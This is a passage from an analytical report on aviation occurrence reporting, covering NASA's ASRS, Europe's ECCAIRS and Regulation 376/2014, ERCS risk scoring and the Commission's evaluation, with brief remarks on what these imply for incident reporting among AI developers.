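| Flight attendants | 1,302 | 1,502 | 2,022 |
| Controllers | 266 | 347 | 432 |
| Mechanics | 260 | 281 | 289 |
| Dispatchers | 233 | 175 | 343 |
| Military and other | 672 | 1,032 | 1,218 |
| Total | 8,846 | 9,881 | 11,992 |
| Alerts issued | 36 | 52 | 35 |

Mechanics do not see fewer hazards than flight attendants by a factor of five or more. They report fewer.

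Reporting habits also change over time. NASA's *What Would You Have Done*, a 2005 issue of CALLBACK, records 42 reports from controllers in May of that year. By June 2026 the monthly figure was 432, a tenfold rise. Reports from airline and air taxi pilots rose less than threefold between the same two months, from 2,408 to 5,792. The difference is more likely to come from controllers acquiring their own reporting programme, which by 2017 was passing reports on to ASRS, than from danger growing faster in control rooms than in cockpits.

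Airlines have had a similar effect. Connell's figures for 2008 imply that people sent about 40% of reports directly to NASA, and by 2025 only 15% came that way. When another airline connects its internal programme to ASRS, the number of reports jumps even if there are no more incidents than before.

People who run reporting programmes tend to interpret both rises and falls in the number of reports as good news. Walsh, in *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*, covered NASA's announcement that intake in 2023 would be 52% above that of 2020, which NASA took as a sign that aviation staff were engaged in safety. But 2020 was the pandemic low, and the 2023 total of 106,087 was slightly below the 107,879 of 2019, so most of the rise probably came from flights resuming. Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*, on a similar programme for charter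 operators, took a fall in reports as an encouraging sign that safety measures were working, though the foundation also planned to check that its members had not simply grown tired of reporting. Either interpretation could be right, but the number of reports alone does not measure safety.

Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) gives an average of 110.2 airliner accidents a year worldwide from 2020 to 2024, and the foundation counted 101 in 2025. ASRS, which covers the US, received far more reports in 2025 than in most of those earlier years. The two series cover different places and neither explains the other, but anyone who used ASRS intake as a measure of danger would have expected accidents to rise.

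Individual reports contain errors. The FAA notes that even senior pilots often misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence, as flight recorders later show, and that some reporters play down their own part in events. Nobody checks a report's accuracy unless an alert leads to an inquiry. The FAA therefore advises against using ASRS data for distributions or trends in general, and recommends using it to find hazards that deserve further study. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* (2024), an entry in an online aviation safety encyclopedia, objects that people still commonly treat the database as statistically valid. Charles Billings, who helped design ASRS, thought its value lay in reading the narratives carefully, not in counting reports.

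A count of matched reports does give a minimum. If the 732 low-altitude records are accurate, at least 732 such events happened, and the true number could be slightly or much higher. That is enough to show that a problem exists, and often to justify fixing it.

Estimating rates requires surveying a chosen sample of people instead of waiting for volunteers. This removes the problem of self-selection, but the results still depend on what people remember. NASA tried this with a survey called NAOMS, which asked pilots how much they had flown and how many events of various kinds they had experienced. The National Academies reviewed the survey and found that a substantial fraction of the answers about both events and flights were implausibly large. Many pilots also seemed to be rounding from memory, and the reviewers suggested that NASA should have asked them to check their logbooks.

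### What text mining adds and cannot fix

Most of the information in ASRS is in the narratives, and a person can read only a limited number of them. Researchers have therefore used the database to test software that analyzes text. *Applications of natural language processing in aviation safety* (Nanyonga, Joiner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 studies, more than half of which used ASRS reports.

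One common method is topic modelling, in which software groups reports by words that tend to occur together, without being given the topics in advance. It can reveal themes that cut across the official categories, and Nanyonga and colleagues cite one study that found previously unreported connections. Other programs are meant to automate analysts' work. One sorted reports by primary cause and agreed with the existing taxonomy in 44% of cases. Another, using the language model BERT, answered about 70% of questions about the reports correctly.

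Those two scores come from older methods, and current language models are far more accurate. But unreported events have always been a bigger obstacle to calculating rates from ASRS than reading accuracy. Even a perfect reading of every narrative wouldn't show how many pilots had the same experience and didn't report it. Researchers outside NASA also work from only the fifth of reports that analysts chose to publish, so their results reflect the analysts' priorities as well as the reporters'.

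More recent work uses ASRS reports to generate scenarios that have not happened yet. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool called HaGen. A safety analyst names an outcome, such as damage to an airliner on final approach in clear weather. A language model then proposes contributing factors and describes how they might combine. The tool also links to the most similar real reports so the analyst can check whether the scenario makes sense.

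One version of the tool first searches for combinations of factors with a high "plausibility" score. For each group size (single factors, pairs, and so on), the tool calculates the fraction of groups in the combination that have appeared in at least one past report with the same outcome, then adds the fractions. For example, a scenario might combine icing and a misheard instruction. If each factor has appeared with the outcome, but never both in the same report, the score is 2/2 + 0/1 = 1. If at least one report with that outcome contains both, the score is 2/2 + 1/1 = 2.

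A combination that appears in one report gets the same score as one that appears in 500. Mascia and colleagues chose this deliberately. They distinguish plausibility from probability and warn that the tool does not predict how likely an event is. This is the right way to use ASRS, since one credible report is enough to prove that something can happen. A scenario's score still depends on what people chose to report, and a factor that nobody has mentioned lowers it, however dangerous the scenario may be. Mascia and colleagues also loosely call the records accidents and prompt the model to describe a plane crash, although ASRS excludes accidents.

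Success is hard to measure here too. The researchers judged realism by comparing each invented scenario with the closest of the real reports they had held back. Showing the model a few examples first raised the share of valid outputs by about 52% in relative terms. Neither measure shows whether the scenarios would help safety analysts find hazards they would otherwise miss.

Language models might do more good inside NASA, where they could read all the incoming reports, including the four-fifths that now go no further than screening. They could group similar reports or flag repeated complaints about the same chart. NASA asked for public comments on ASRS in 2025 and received 640. One recommended using language models to summarise the reports, and another warned that automated processing would probably harm safety if it could not guarantee anonymity. NASA replied that it and the FAA were considering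 better processing techniques, if they could find the resources.

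## 1993 to 2015: how Europe joined its national databases into one

ASRS has always been a single national system. In Europe, each country collected its own incident reports. The national databases could not exchange records, and some countries had no computer system for storing reports.

In a hypothetical case, an Irish airliner is about to land at a Spanish airport when a contractor's truck drives onto the runway. The crew breaks off the landing and nobody is hurt. The captain tells the airline, which reports to the Irish authority, while the controller and the airport report to the Spanish authority. Each authority has only part of the story, and if their databases are incompatible, software can't combine the two parts.

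### A shared format before a duty to share

The European Commission, the EU's executive, began a study of incident reporting in 1989. In 1993 its research arm, the Joint Research Centre, launched a pilot called the European Coordination Centre for Accident and Incident Reporting Systems, or ECCAIRS, according to EASA's *Annual Safety Review 2014*. The researchers wanted to combine records from incompatible national databases and to offer software to countries that had no database. According to the official ECCAIRS history, the project proved feasible in 1995, though ECCAIRS training slides from 2015 date the pilot itself to that year.

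The software also needed a common vocabulary, and ICAO already had one. ICAO began work in 1974 on ADREP, a data system for monitoring accident rates and trends, and made its first analysis in 1979. The ADREP taxonomy consists of attributes, such as the phase of flight, and the values each attribute can take, such as "landing". The edition that ICAO (2010) issued for use in ECCAIRS runs to 235 pages and is detailed enough to give the latitude of an airport its own numbered entry.

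Agreeing on terms was easier than agreeing on which events each one covered. In 1999 ICAO and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a US government and industry group, set up a Common Taxonomy Team to write shared definitions. As SKYbrary's *CAST/ICAO Common Taxonomy Team (CICTT)* explains, older taxonomies often had no place for hazards that came with new technology. For example, if a drone loses its radio link and leaves its flight path, one analyst might call it a loss of control and another an equipment failure. Under the team's 2011 amendment, analysts should code the event as loss of control, unless a broken component caused the link to fail, in which case they should code only the component failure. The taxonomy contains many such small rulings, and the team has to keep making new ones.

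Europe had to convert its data from the 1987 version of ADREP to the 2000 version, which ICAO finalised in 2001. *Coordination centre for the mandatory reporting of air incidents*, a notice from CORDIS, the EU's research information service, sought contractors to make this change in ECCAIRS and to extend the system to ten member states, and later to all fifteen in the EU at the time. The ECCAIRS software and the ADREP vocabulary already existed by the time European law required countries to exchange their reports.

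### What the 2003 directive left out

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2003/42/EC* (2003) gave member states until July 2005 to make pilots, controllers, mechanics and other listed staff report occurrences to a national authority. The authority had to store the reports in a database compatible with the Commission's software and open it to the other states. In 2007, one Commission regulation created the European Central Repository (ECR) and another governed the release of its contents to outsiders. By September 2012 the repository held about 628,000 occurrences.

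In a survey for the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2012), which made the case for a new law, 20 member states said they never or very rarely used the pooled data.

A directive sets an aim and leaves each country to write its own law, which was part of the problem. France and Germany had similar amounts of air traffic, but France collected about 45,000 occurrences a year and Germany about 1,500. French law encouraged staff to report incidents beyond those on the directive's list and punished people who failed to report, while Germany applied the directive much more narrowly. The counts were therefore not a reliable way to compare safety in the two countries. One member state had added only two occurrences to the repository since 2008.

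The records that did arrive often contained too little information to analyse. According to the European Commission, 57% left out the type of operation, so an analyst could not tell whether the aircraft was an airliner or a private plane. The type of event was missing from 44%, the occurrence category from 34% and the local date from 18%. The Commission partly blamed the shared taxonomy, ADREP, which was so complicated that staff left fields empty or coded similar events differently. Many authorities also lacked the staff or training to use it.

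Records also lost detail when states de-identified them. The directive told states to keep names out of the database, and many also deleted anything that might identify the airline. Some deleted so much that analysts could no longer tell whether two records described the same event. The access rules also prevented authorities from reading the narratives in other countries' records. The Spanish authority might therefore have found a record of a runway incursion in the repository, but not the airline's name or the captain's account of where the truck came from.

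States imposed these restrictions because some worried that others would use the data to compare airlines or airports. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021) confirms that states held back uploads for this reason. AI developers would have a stronger motive to withhold records because, unlike national authorities, they compete for customers.

Individuals also feared being punished for what they reported. In the Delta case, Dutch prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers over a 1998 incident that the controllers had themselves reported. The court found them guilty but imposed no sentence. During the proceedings, the number of incident reports from controllers fell by half. The Commission knew of no other conviction over an occurrence, apart from cases of gross negligence or wilful violation, and thought that staff were more likely to be publicly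 blamed or dismissed than prosecuted. Even so, the Delta case showed that a single prosecution could sharply reduce reporting.

The directive required states to collect, evaluate and store reports, but had no rules for analysing them or acting on the results. Some authorities did so anyway, while others only stored the reports, partly because they lacked staff.

### The case for a new law

The Commission pointed to two crashes to show what was at stake. In August 2005 a Boeing 737 of the Cypriot airline Helios Airways crashed in Greece after its cabin failed to pressurise. The same aircraft had had a pressurisation incident a few months before, and the Greek investigators found 171 reports in the ASRS database, from 1994 to 2004, of air conditioning and pressurisation problems on 737s. In June 2009 an Air France Airbus crashed into the Atlantic after ice blocked the probes that measure its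 speed. Airbus later identified 32 earlier events in which ice had probably blocked at least two probes, ten of them in the first five months of 2009.

The Commission suggested that better handling of these warnings might have prevented both accidents. That is possible, but warnings are much easier to pick out after a crash, and 171 reports in a decade on a very common aircraft may not have looked alarming at the time. NASA had already collected these reports, so the Helios case is a better argument for making somebody responsible for acting on reports than for collecting more of them.

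The statistical argument was weaker. The European Commission compared North America, which complied fully with ICAO's reporting rules and had 1.6 fatal accidents per 10 million flights, with European countries outside the EASA system, which mostly did not comply and had 32.9. But rich countries with modern fleets differ from poorer ones in many ways besides their reporting. Later in the same paper, the Commission gave a rate of 1.6 accidents per 10 million flights for Europe, apparently meaning fatal accidents in the EASA countries. If so, those countries had the same fatal accident rate as North America while using the reporting system that the Commission described as broken.

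The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) summarised the three remedies the Commission had considered: make limited changes to the directive and issue guidance, rewrite the law while leaving collection to the member states, or hand the whole task to EASA. The Commission chose the second, which led to Regulation 376/2014. The regulation has applied since 15 November 2015 and, unlike a directive, directly binds people and companies in every member state.

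### Who has to report the truck

The European Union's regulation requires people in certain jobs to report. At the Spanish airport, these include the captain, the controller and the staff who manage the airport's safety. They normally report to their employers, which pass the reports on. Before the regulation, authorities were already getting about 98% of their reports from organisations, although the directive required individuals to report to the authority.

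The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1018* (2015) lists the occurrences that must be reported. It has separate lists for flying, for technical faults and maintenance, for air traffic services, and for airports and ground handling, plus a simpler list for simpler aircraft. "Actual or potential" runway incursions appear on the lists for pilots, controllers and airports. Because potential incursions count, nobody has to decide how close a vehicle came before reporting it. The near-collision entries cover vehicles as well. Other entries are broader still, such as any occurrence in which human performance could have contributed to an accident.

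One event may therefore produce three mandatory reports. The overlap is deliberate, because the captain knows when the crew saw the truck, the controller knows what instructions the driver received, and airport staff know who let the truck in. The overlap also makes it risky to withhold a report. Under the regulation's preamble, anyone who intentionally fails to make a required report should lose the protection described below. They can also face a penalty.

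The truck driver probably knows most about why the truck was there, but is not on the list of people who must report. Drivers who fuel, tow or de-ice aircraft must report, but the regulation does not mention building workers. The driver can use the voluntary channel, which every organisation, every member state and EASA must provide. So can a flight attendant who saw the truck from a window, or another worker who noticed a week earlier that the stop sign at the crossing was easy to miss. Employers must forward voluntary reports that may involve a safety risk "in a timely manner", but there is no fixed deadline. A member state may require employers to forward all voluntary reports.

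### From the cockpit to the repository

Suppose the truck enters the runway on the morning of 1 March and the captain reports it to the airline on the morning of 3 March. The deadlines then run as follows.

| Step | Legal limit | Date in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Captain reports to the airline | 72 hours after becoming aware of the event | 4 March |
| Airline reports to the Irish authority | 72 hours after becoming aware of the event | 6 March |
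| Airline sends any preliminary analysis and the action it plans | 30 days after the captain's report | 2 April |
| Airline sends its final analysis, where required | In principle, three months after the report | 3 June |
| Irish authority sends the report to the ECR | 30 days after entering it in the national database | 19 April, if entered on 20 March |
| Irish authority adds the analysis and follow-up | Two months after storing them nationally | 10 August, if stored on 10 June |

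The airport and the air traffic service report to the Spanish authority by the same deadlines. Organisations that EASA itself certifies, such as aircraft designers, report to EASA.

The European Union set no deadline for a national authority to enter a report in its database, and the 30 days for transferring the report to the repository start only with that entry. Even in the example, the captain's account may reach the repository seven weeks after the event. That is fast enough to find a pattern across countries but too slow to prevent a similar incident the next morning. For urgent cases, the regulation requires an authority to forward information as soon as possible when it spots a safety matter of interest to another country.

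An organisation must send an analysis within 30 days only if it finds an actual or potential safety risk, although the authority can request an analysis in other cases. Here the airport would probably find such a risk. It might conclude that the contractor's route crossed the runway at a badly marked point, and decide to close the crossing and escort the trucks. It must then carry out these measures, check whether they work, and tell its staff what resulted from the reports. If the Spanish authority thinks the measures are inadequate, it must make sure that the airport does more, which NASA cannot do.

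If the truck came close enough for the event to count as a serious incident, the accident investigators' preliminary facts and final report also go into the repository.

### What the record contains

To prevent the empty records of the previous decade, the regulation lists fields that every mandatory report must contain. Voluntary reports should contain them as far as possible. For the captain's report, the main ones might look like this:

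| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Headline | Landing broken off because of truck on runway |
| Date and place | 1 March; Spain; code of the airport and position on it |
| Occurrence class and category | Incident; runway incursion |
| Aircraft | Make and model, serial number, registration, call sign |
| Operation | Name of the airline; passenger flight |
| Flight | Departure point, destination, phase of flight, mass group |
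| Air traffic control | Name of the unit and whether it contributed |
| Damage and injuries | None |
| Narrative | The captain's account and the language it is in |
| Risk classification | A score for how dangerous the event could have been |

The authority may enter "unknown" if nobody supplied the information, but it is supposed to avoid this and add the information later. It must also check the stored record against the original report and review the risk classification that the organisation proposed. The common method for classifying risk, the European Risk Classification Scheme (ERCS), did not yet exist in 2015.

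The date and call sign let analysts match the Irish record with the two Spanish ones. The earlier deletions had often made such matching impossible. The 2014 list has fields for the number of injuries but none for the number of people on board, so unless the captain's narrative mentions that there were 150, an analyst has to estimate the figure from the aircraft type.

The record names the airline and the exact aircraft. The databases hold what EU law calls "disidentified" information, which contains no personal data such as names or addresses. "Anonymised" information would also leave out the organisations and any other detail that might identify someone. An official who knows the flight and the date could probably learn the captain's name by calling the airline. NASA relies mainly on hiding reporters' identities, while the European system depends more on rules about what officials and employers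 may do with what they know.

### Who may read it

Aviation regulators and accident investigators in the EU have full online access to the repository, including the narratives, so the Spanish authority can now read an Irish captain's account.

Everyone else has to apply for information, and the European Union lists the "interested parties" that may do so, among them airlines, manufacturers, airports, maintenance companies, foreign aviation authorities and safety researchers. A national contact point judges each request, may refuse it, and releases no more than the purpose requires. An airline can get details about its own operations but normally only aggregated or anonymised information about other companies. Pilots and controllers who apply as individuals can get only information about their own field of work. Recipients may not use the information for commercial purposes, or pass it on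 without written consent.

Journalists and passengers are not on the list, so they have to rely on the safety review that each member state must now publish at least once a year, with aggregated figures, trends and the action taken. This review was optional under the directive. Unlike the ASRS database, the European one is closed to the public, which probably made it easier for states to hand over full narratives and airline names but leaves people outside the industry with few ways to check whether the authorities have overlooked something.

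### Just culture and its exceptions

The regulation defines just culture as one in which people are not punished for acts, omissions or decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", while gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated. The definition alone gives the truck driver little to rely on. The practical protection comes from four more specific rules:

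- Authorities and organisations may use information from occurrence reports only to maintain or improve aviation safety, and never to assign blame or liability.
- A member state must not start proceedings over an unpremeditated or inadvertent breach of the law that it knows about only because somebody reported it.
- If disciplinary or administrative proceedings begin anyway, nobody may use the reports in them against the reporter or anyone the reports mention.
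- An employer, or a company that uses a contractor's staff, may not penalise those people because of what a report contains.

Each organisation must consult its staff representatives and adopt internal rules that put the last of these into practice. Each country must name a body to which staff can complain if an employer breaks them.

The last three rules have two exceptions. The first is wilful misconduct. The second has a deliberately high threshold and applies only if the person showed a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" and a profound failure of professional responsibility, and caused foreseeable damage or seriously compromised safety.

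The protection applies if the driver misheard the controller or missed a badly placed sign. It covers people mentioned in a report as well as those who file one, so it should cover the driver even if only the captain and the controller reported. It does not apply if the driver saw a red stop light and crossed the runway to save five minutes. A driver who was looking at a phone falls somewhere between these cases, and the regulation has no test that would settle the matter in advance. The company that first applies its internal rules to the case may also be the one that sent the driver out without proper training.

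The source of the information also matters. If a passenger films the truck and the evening news shows the video, the authority no longer knows about the event only from reports, so it may open administrative proceedings based on the video. It still may not use the driver's own report against the driver. The American waiver of penalties, by contrast, is meant for violations that the FAA discovers by means other than the report. Just culture also does not prevent an authority from acting to protect safety, for example by requiring the driver to retrain before returning to the airfield.

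The largest gap in the protection is in the courts. The ban on proceedings is subject to national criminal law, and the regulation also leaves civil claims by third parties to national law. Member states may extend the protection to criminal and civil cases but do not have to. The regulation would therefore not necessarily have prevented the prosecution of the three Dutch controllers, although that case had done more than any other to show how quickly people can stop reporting. The European Commission had concluded in 2012 that the EU lacked the power to decide how national courts use occurrence reports. The regulation instead requires safety and judicial authorities to agree in advance on how to balance the needs of justice against the need to maintain reporting.

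## 2015 to 2026: how Europe ranks risks from the reports, and what its own evaluation found

National authorities and EASA sent 291,458 reports to the ECR in 2019, according to the European Commission. One event can produce several reports, and the truck on the Spanish runway could have accounted for three of these. There are too many reports to study each one closely, so the 2014 regulation required the Commission to develop a common method for judging how dangerous each occurrence could have been.

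That method is the European Risk Classification Scheme (ERCS). The Commission, the member states and EASA had developed it by May 2017, but it became law only with *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020), which has applied since January 2021.

### Scoring the truck on the runway

An ERCS score is a letter followed by a digit. The letter stands for the worst accident the occurrence was likely to become, and the digit for how much was left to prevent that accident. The actual outcome doesn't affect the score, so an event can get one of the worst scores even if nobody was hurt.

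To find the letter, the analyst first decides which of the scheme's ten accident types was most likely: collision in the air, collision on a runway, collision with terrain, collision with an obstacle in flight, loss of control ("aircraft upset" in the scheme), leaving the runway, fire or loss of cabin pressure, damage on the ground, a security event, or other injuries. The analyst then estimates, mainly from the size of the aircraft, how many people could have died.

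| Possible deaths | Typical aircraft | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | Airliner with room for more than 100 passengers | X |
| 20 to 100 | Medium-sized aircraft | S |
| 2 to 19 | Small certified aircraft | M |
| 1 | Aircraft that needs no EASA certificate | I |
| None, injuries only | Any | E |

An event that could not have led to an accident gets an A. A large cargo aircraft gets an X, as an airliner of the same size does, even though it may carry only its crew. The table caps the score for some types of accident. Leaving the runway, for example, cannot get an X.

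The truck case is easy. The likely accident was a runway collision, and the airliner had room for more than 100 passengers, so the letter is X. The analyst does not need to know how many people were on board.

The digit takes more judgment. The scheme lists eight barriers that can prevent an accident, in the order they normally come into play, and gives each a weight. The analyst identifies the barrier that stopped the event, then adds its weight to those of the later barriers that would still have been available. Earlier barriers don't count, because the event had already got past them, and neither do barriers that failed or do not apply. The digit is half the total, rounded up. A digit of 0 means that no barrier was left and the accident happened.

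The truck's digit depends on details that a short report may leave out. Here are three versions of the event:

| Barrier and weight | Crew sees the truck at the last moment | Crew sees it early, airport has no warning system | Crew sees it early, airport has a warning system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Design of aircraft, equipment and infrastructure (5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Planning before the flight or other activity (2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
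| 3. Rules and procedures (3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Awareness of the danger, and action (2) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5. Warning systems (3) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 6. Late recovery (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7. Protections that soften the outcome, including luck (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8. Low energy (1) | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Total | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Score | X1 | X2 | X4 |
| Colour | Red (high risk) | Red (high risk) | Yellow (elevated risk) |
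| Numerical value | 100,000 | 10,000 | 100 |

The second and third versions differ only in a warning system that was never needed. The scheme lets the analyst count an untested barrier as "remaining assumed", and here that assumption makes the event look a hundred times less dangerous. An analyst who thought nothing would have softened the collision would take one point off the third version, which would then score X3 and be worth 1,000. The regulation also sets no time or distance at which a crew's ordinary action becomes "late recovery". Two careful analysts could therefore score the same captain's account very differently.

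EASA and the member states can add up the scores' numerical values to compare one type of accident with another. The value rises tenfold each time the digit drops by one. For the same digit, S is worth half as much as X, M a tenth, I a hundredth and E a thousandth. One X1 event therefore counts as much as 1,000 events that score X4.

The frayed wire that a mechanic found behind a galley oven scores at the low end of the scale. The likely accident is a fire on an airliner, so the letter is again X. But maintenance, which belongs to the first barrier, stopped the event. If the analyst counts all the later barriers that could apply, the total is 17 and the score is X9, which has a value of 0.001. The value for the truck in the first version is 100 million times as high.

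The weighting is a reasonable guide to urgency, since the runway crossing can't wait until the next working day, as the wire can. It is a fragile measure of a whole category of risk, because the total for runway collisions will depend on a handful of red events and on what analysts assumed about them. The regulation does not explain how the Commission chose the weights, but it acknowledges that low-scoring events can add to the danger of others and deserve deeper analysis.

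The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/2082* (2021) provides checks besides the national authority's review. It has rules for reviewing, amending and endorsing scores, and for monitoring how well the ERCS fits with other schemes.

The ERCS also depends on decades of agreement about how aircraft crash and what prevents crashes. To score an incident in which an AI agent nearly deleted a customer's records, analysts would first need an agreed list of the worst likely outcomes and the barriers that could prevent them.

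### From scores to a European plan

A high score draws attention to an event, but people still have to work out what caused it and whether it could happen elsewhere. Airlines, airports and national authorities do part of that work, and EASA looks for problems that affect Europe as a whole.

EASA analyses the reports it receives directly from the organisations it oversees, such as aircraft designers. For everything else, it works with two kinds of group, which the European Commission describes in its evaluation of the 2014 regulation.

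The Network of Analysts consists of EASA, the Commission and the national authorities. It began as a voluntary network in 2011, and the 2014 regulation made it official. Its members combine data from different countries to see which hazards European countries share. At the time of the evaluation, the network met twice a year.

The Collaborative Analysis Groups bring in people from industry. There were six, covering airports and ground handling, air traffic management, balloons, commercial aeroplanes, general aviation, and human factors. Each met up to three times a year. Members review the available data, arrange deeper studies, and report on whether earlier safety measures have worked.

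Suppose the Network of Analysts notices trucks straying onto runways in five countries. The airport group could then look into how contractors get their instructions, and might find that drivers in all five countries were following maps that left out the stop lines. A national authority working alone would probably not have found that. The groups meet two or three times a year, so they are suited to slow, widespread problems rather than to a crossing that is dangerous this week.

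Their findings go into safety risk portfolios, which list the main risks in each branch of aviation. EASA uses the portfolios to draw up the European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS), which sets priorities and assigns actions to EASA, the member states and others. The other main product, the Annual Safety Review, also informs the Plan.

According to EASA's *ASR 2026* (2026), the latest Review came out on 26 October 2026 and compares safety in 2025 with the ten years before. The previous edition, EASA's *Annual Safety Review 2025* (2025), covers 2024. That year, Europe had more than 7.7 million flights, and EASA counted three fatal accidents in European commercial air transport, with three deaths. Worldwide, 14 fatal airline accidents killed 304 people. Small private aeroplanes in Europe had 27 fatal accidents, which killed 44 people.

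Reports have probably helped to make runway collisions a priority. AIN's *European Fatal Air Accidents Rise with Traffic Levels* (2025) lists them among the key risk areas in the 2025 Review, together with aircraft upset and collisions in the air. EASA draws on both the ECR and its own occurrence database for the Review. European airliners very rarely collide with anything on a runway, so those accidents alone would be unlikely to put runway collisions near the top of the list, but reports of near misses could. It is hard to say how much the reports added, because EASA also uses accident data from ICAO, the member states and industry, and a disastrous runway collision anywhere in the world would have drawn attention to the risk even without European reports.

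### How the Commission evaluated the regulation

The 2014 regulation required the Commission to report on its effects by November 2020. The Commission published *Implementation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2020), a short report to the European Parliament and the member states, followed by the full evaluation in February 2021. Both draw on an outside contractor's study and cover 2015 to 2019, before the ERCS came into force, so neither can show how well the scores work.

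The contractor estimated the regulation's effect using an interrupted time series. This method uses figures from before a law to forecast what would have happened without it, then compares the forecast with what did happen. The contractor used data from 2009 to 2015, along with other variables such as the amount of air traffic, to forecast reporting and accidents up to 2019. The method is useful when a law applies everywhere at once, because there is no group unaffected by the law to compare with. Its weakness is that anything else that changed at about the same time looks like an effect of the law.

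The contractor also surveyed people who work with the regulation. Of the 99 who responded, 32 left the questionnaire unfinished. National authorities supplied 34 of the responses, and no airport operator took part. The evaluation also drew on 39 interviews, three workshops and a public consultation with 198 responses. The complaints are more persuasive than the praise, because many of the people consulted ran the system they were judging.

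### More reports in slightly better condition

The European Commission cites the growth of the ECR as its clearest success. The repository grew from 1,125,264 reports at the end of 2014 to 2,548,578 at the end of 2019.

Those totals exaggerate the change, because a database that keeps its old records grows even if reporting stays flat. States and EASA added just over 200,000 reports in 2015. At that rate, the repository would still have nearly doubled by the end of 2019, to more than 2.1 million reports. A better measure is the number of reports added each year, which rose by about 45% between 2015 and 2019. That was more than the contractor had forecast from past trends and rising traffic, so the regulation very probably did increase reporting.

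The content of the extra reports is less clear. The Commission could not separate mandatory from voluntary reports, because many authorities store both kinds together. Some authorities also fail to match duplicates, so one occurrence reported by the captain, the controller and the airport may be counted three times. Of 71 people who answered the survey questions about coverage, 45 thought that all dangerous occurrences reached the authorities, and 41 thought that the reports gave a complete and clear picture of the risks. The authorities were mostly satisfied, but companies and associations, whose staff write most of the reports, said that some occurrences still went unreported.

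Records also became about 10% more complete. The contractor measured this by checking how often each mandatory field contained something, so a field marked "unknown" would apparently count as complete. In 2012 more than half of the records lacked the type of operation, so a gain of 10% would have left many gaps. Staff complained that the long list of fields took time to fill in and that some fields were irrelevant to their work.

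Outsiders made little use of the data. From the start of the regulation to the end of 2019, airlines, researchers and other interested parties made 86 requests for information from the ECR, and the authorities refused six, according to the European Commission. That is about 21 requests a year for a database of more than two million records.

### Little sign of better analysis

The old directive did not address analysis, and the 2014 regulation was meant to correct that. In November 2020 the Commission told the Parliament that it had seen considerable progress in analysis, but three months later it wrote in its full evaluation that there seemed to be no improvement in analysis and follow-up.

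The disagreement is partly about who does the analysis. The Commission credits the regulation with better work at the European level, through the Network of Analysts and the Plan. But it found that national authorities had too few people, too little expertise and no shared understanding of what "analysis" meant. The regulation has detailed rules for collecting, coding and storing reports but only general ones for learning from them. Authorities said they spent so much effort collecting, coding and storing reports that they had little time to learn from them.

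At a workshop, 23 of 25 industry representatives said it was unclear what happened to reports once they reached the authorities. Some called the ECR a "black hole". Fewer than half of the participants had taken preventive or corrective action because of an analysis, though almost all had used analyses in other ways, for example in training. Many companies already had to analyse their own occurrences under older safety rules, so the regulation may have contributed little even to these results.

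People can also become less likely to report if they never hear back from the authorities. NASA addresses this problem with its CALLBACK newsletter. Europe's annual reviews are a poor substitute, because readers can't tell from aggregated figures whether anyone looked into a particular report.

Two other weaknesses made analysis harder. Some states uploaded reports that concerned another country without telling its authority. For instance, the Irish authority might send the captain's account to the ECR without the Spanish authority knowing it was there. Consultation participants also wanted analysts to use exposure data and not rely on occurrence counts alone. The flight figures were available, so the problem was the method more than the data.

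The regulation also does not make clear who should step in when a company or authority does the job badly. A state may divide the work among several authorities, and the regulation does not explicitly require any of them to oversee all of it. In some countries, accident investigators collect the reports but have little power to supervise the companies that send them. The Commission called this lack of clarity the regulation's main deficiency.

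### Reporters who can still be identified

The Commission found 11 states that had failed to name a suitable body to hear staff complaints about being punished over a report. It sent formal warnings to ten of them and took a further legal step against the eleventh, which then complied. Only four of 31 participants in the industry workshop knew whether their country had such a body. Only six of the states that had named one had given it the powers it needed, according to the evaluation's consultation summary.

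Only seven member states had any kind of advance agreement with the courts. The Commission found no sign that anyone had misused data from the ECR itself, but reporters in states without an agreement are still exposed to national prosecutions like the one in the Delta case.

All the authorities and most companies had ways to remove names from reports, but in small organisations the circumstances could still reveal the people involved. If an airport has one controller on duty at night, a report about an unclear instruction at 2 a.m. identifies that controller to everyone who works there. An analyst could remove the time and place, but then nobody could match the report with the pilot's account. The European Commission recognised this traceability problem but offered no solution, and better rules may not solve it. Staff also occasionally entered personal details into a database by mistake.

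A pool of reports from frontier AI developers would be more like the small airport than the large airline, because with only a few companies taking part, a description of the model and the failure might be enough to identify the developer.

### What the regulation cost

The European Commission estimated that the regulation cost European aviation €15.3 million in 2018, about twice as much as in 2015. National authorities' costs rose from about €2 million in 2014 to almost €8 million in 2019, and each authority needed about three more full-time staff on average. Their 2019 costs work out to roughly €27 per report, close to the $24 per report for NASA's ASRS contract. EASA's costs rose by about €700,000 a year, most of which went on collecting and processing reports.

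The Commission compared these costs with benefits of €66.48 million from 2015 to 2019 and calculated a cost-benefit ratio of 1.14, or €1.14 of benefit for each euro of cost. It concluded that the benefits clearly outweighed the costs.

That conclusion is too strong. A ratio of 1.14 implies costs of about €58 million, so the surplus is only about €8 million over several years. If the true benefits were 13% lower, there would be no surplus. The cost figures are also weak, because only three companies returned completed questionnaires (a ground handler, a maintenance company and a manufacturer), and the contractor had to extrapolate from these and the authorities' answers to the whole of Europe.

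The estimate of benefits is weaker still, because the contractor based it on a possible reduction in accidents and serious incidents. The ratio holds only if the regulation prevented accidents, so it cannot be separate evidence that the regulation worked.

### Whether the regulation reduced accidents

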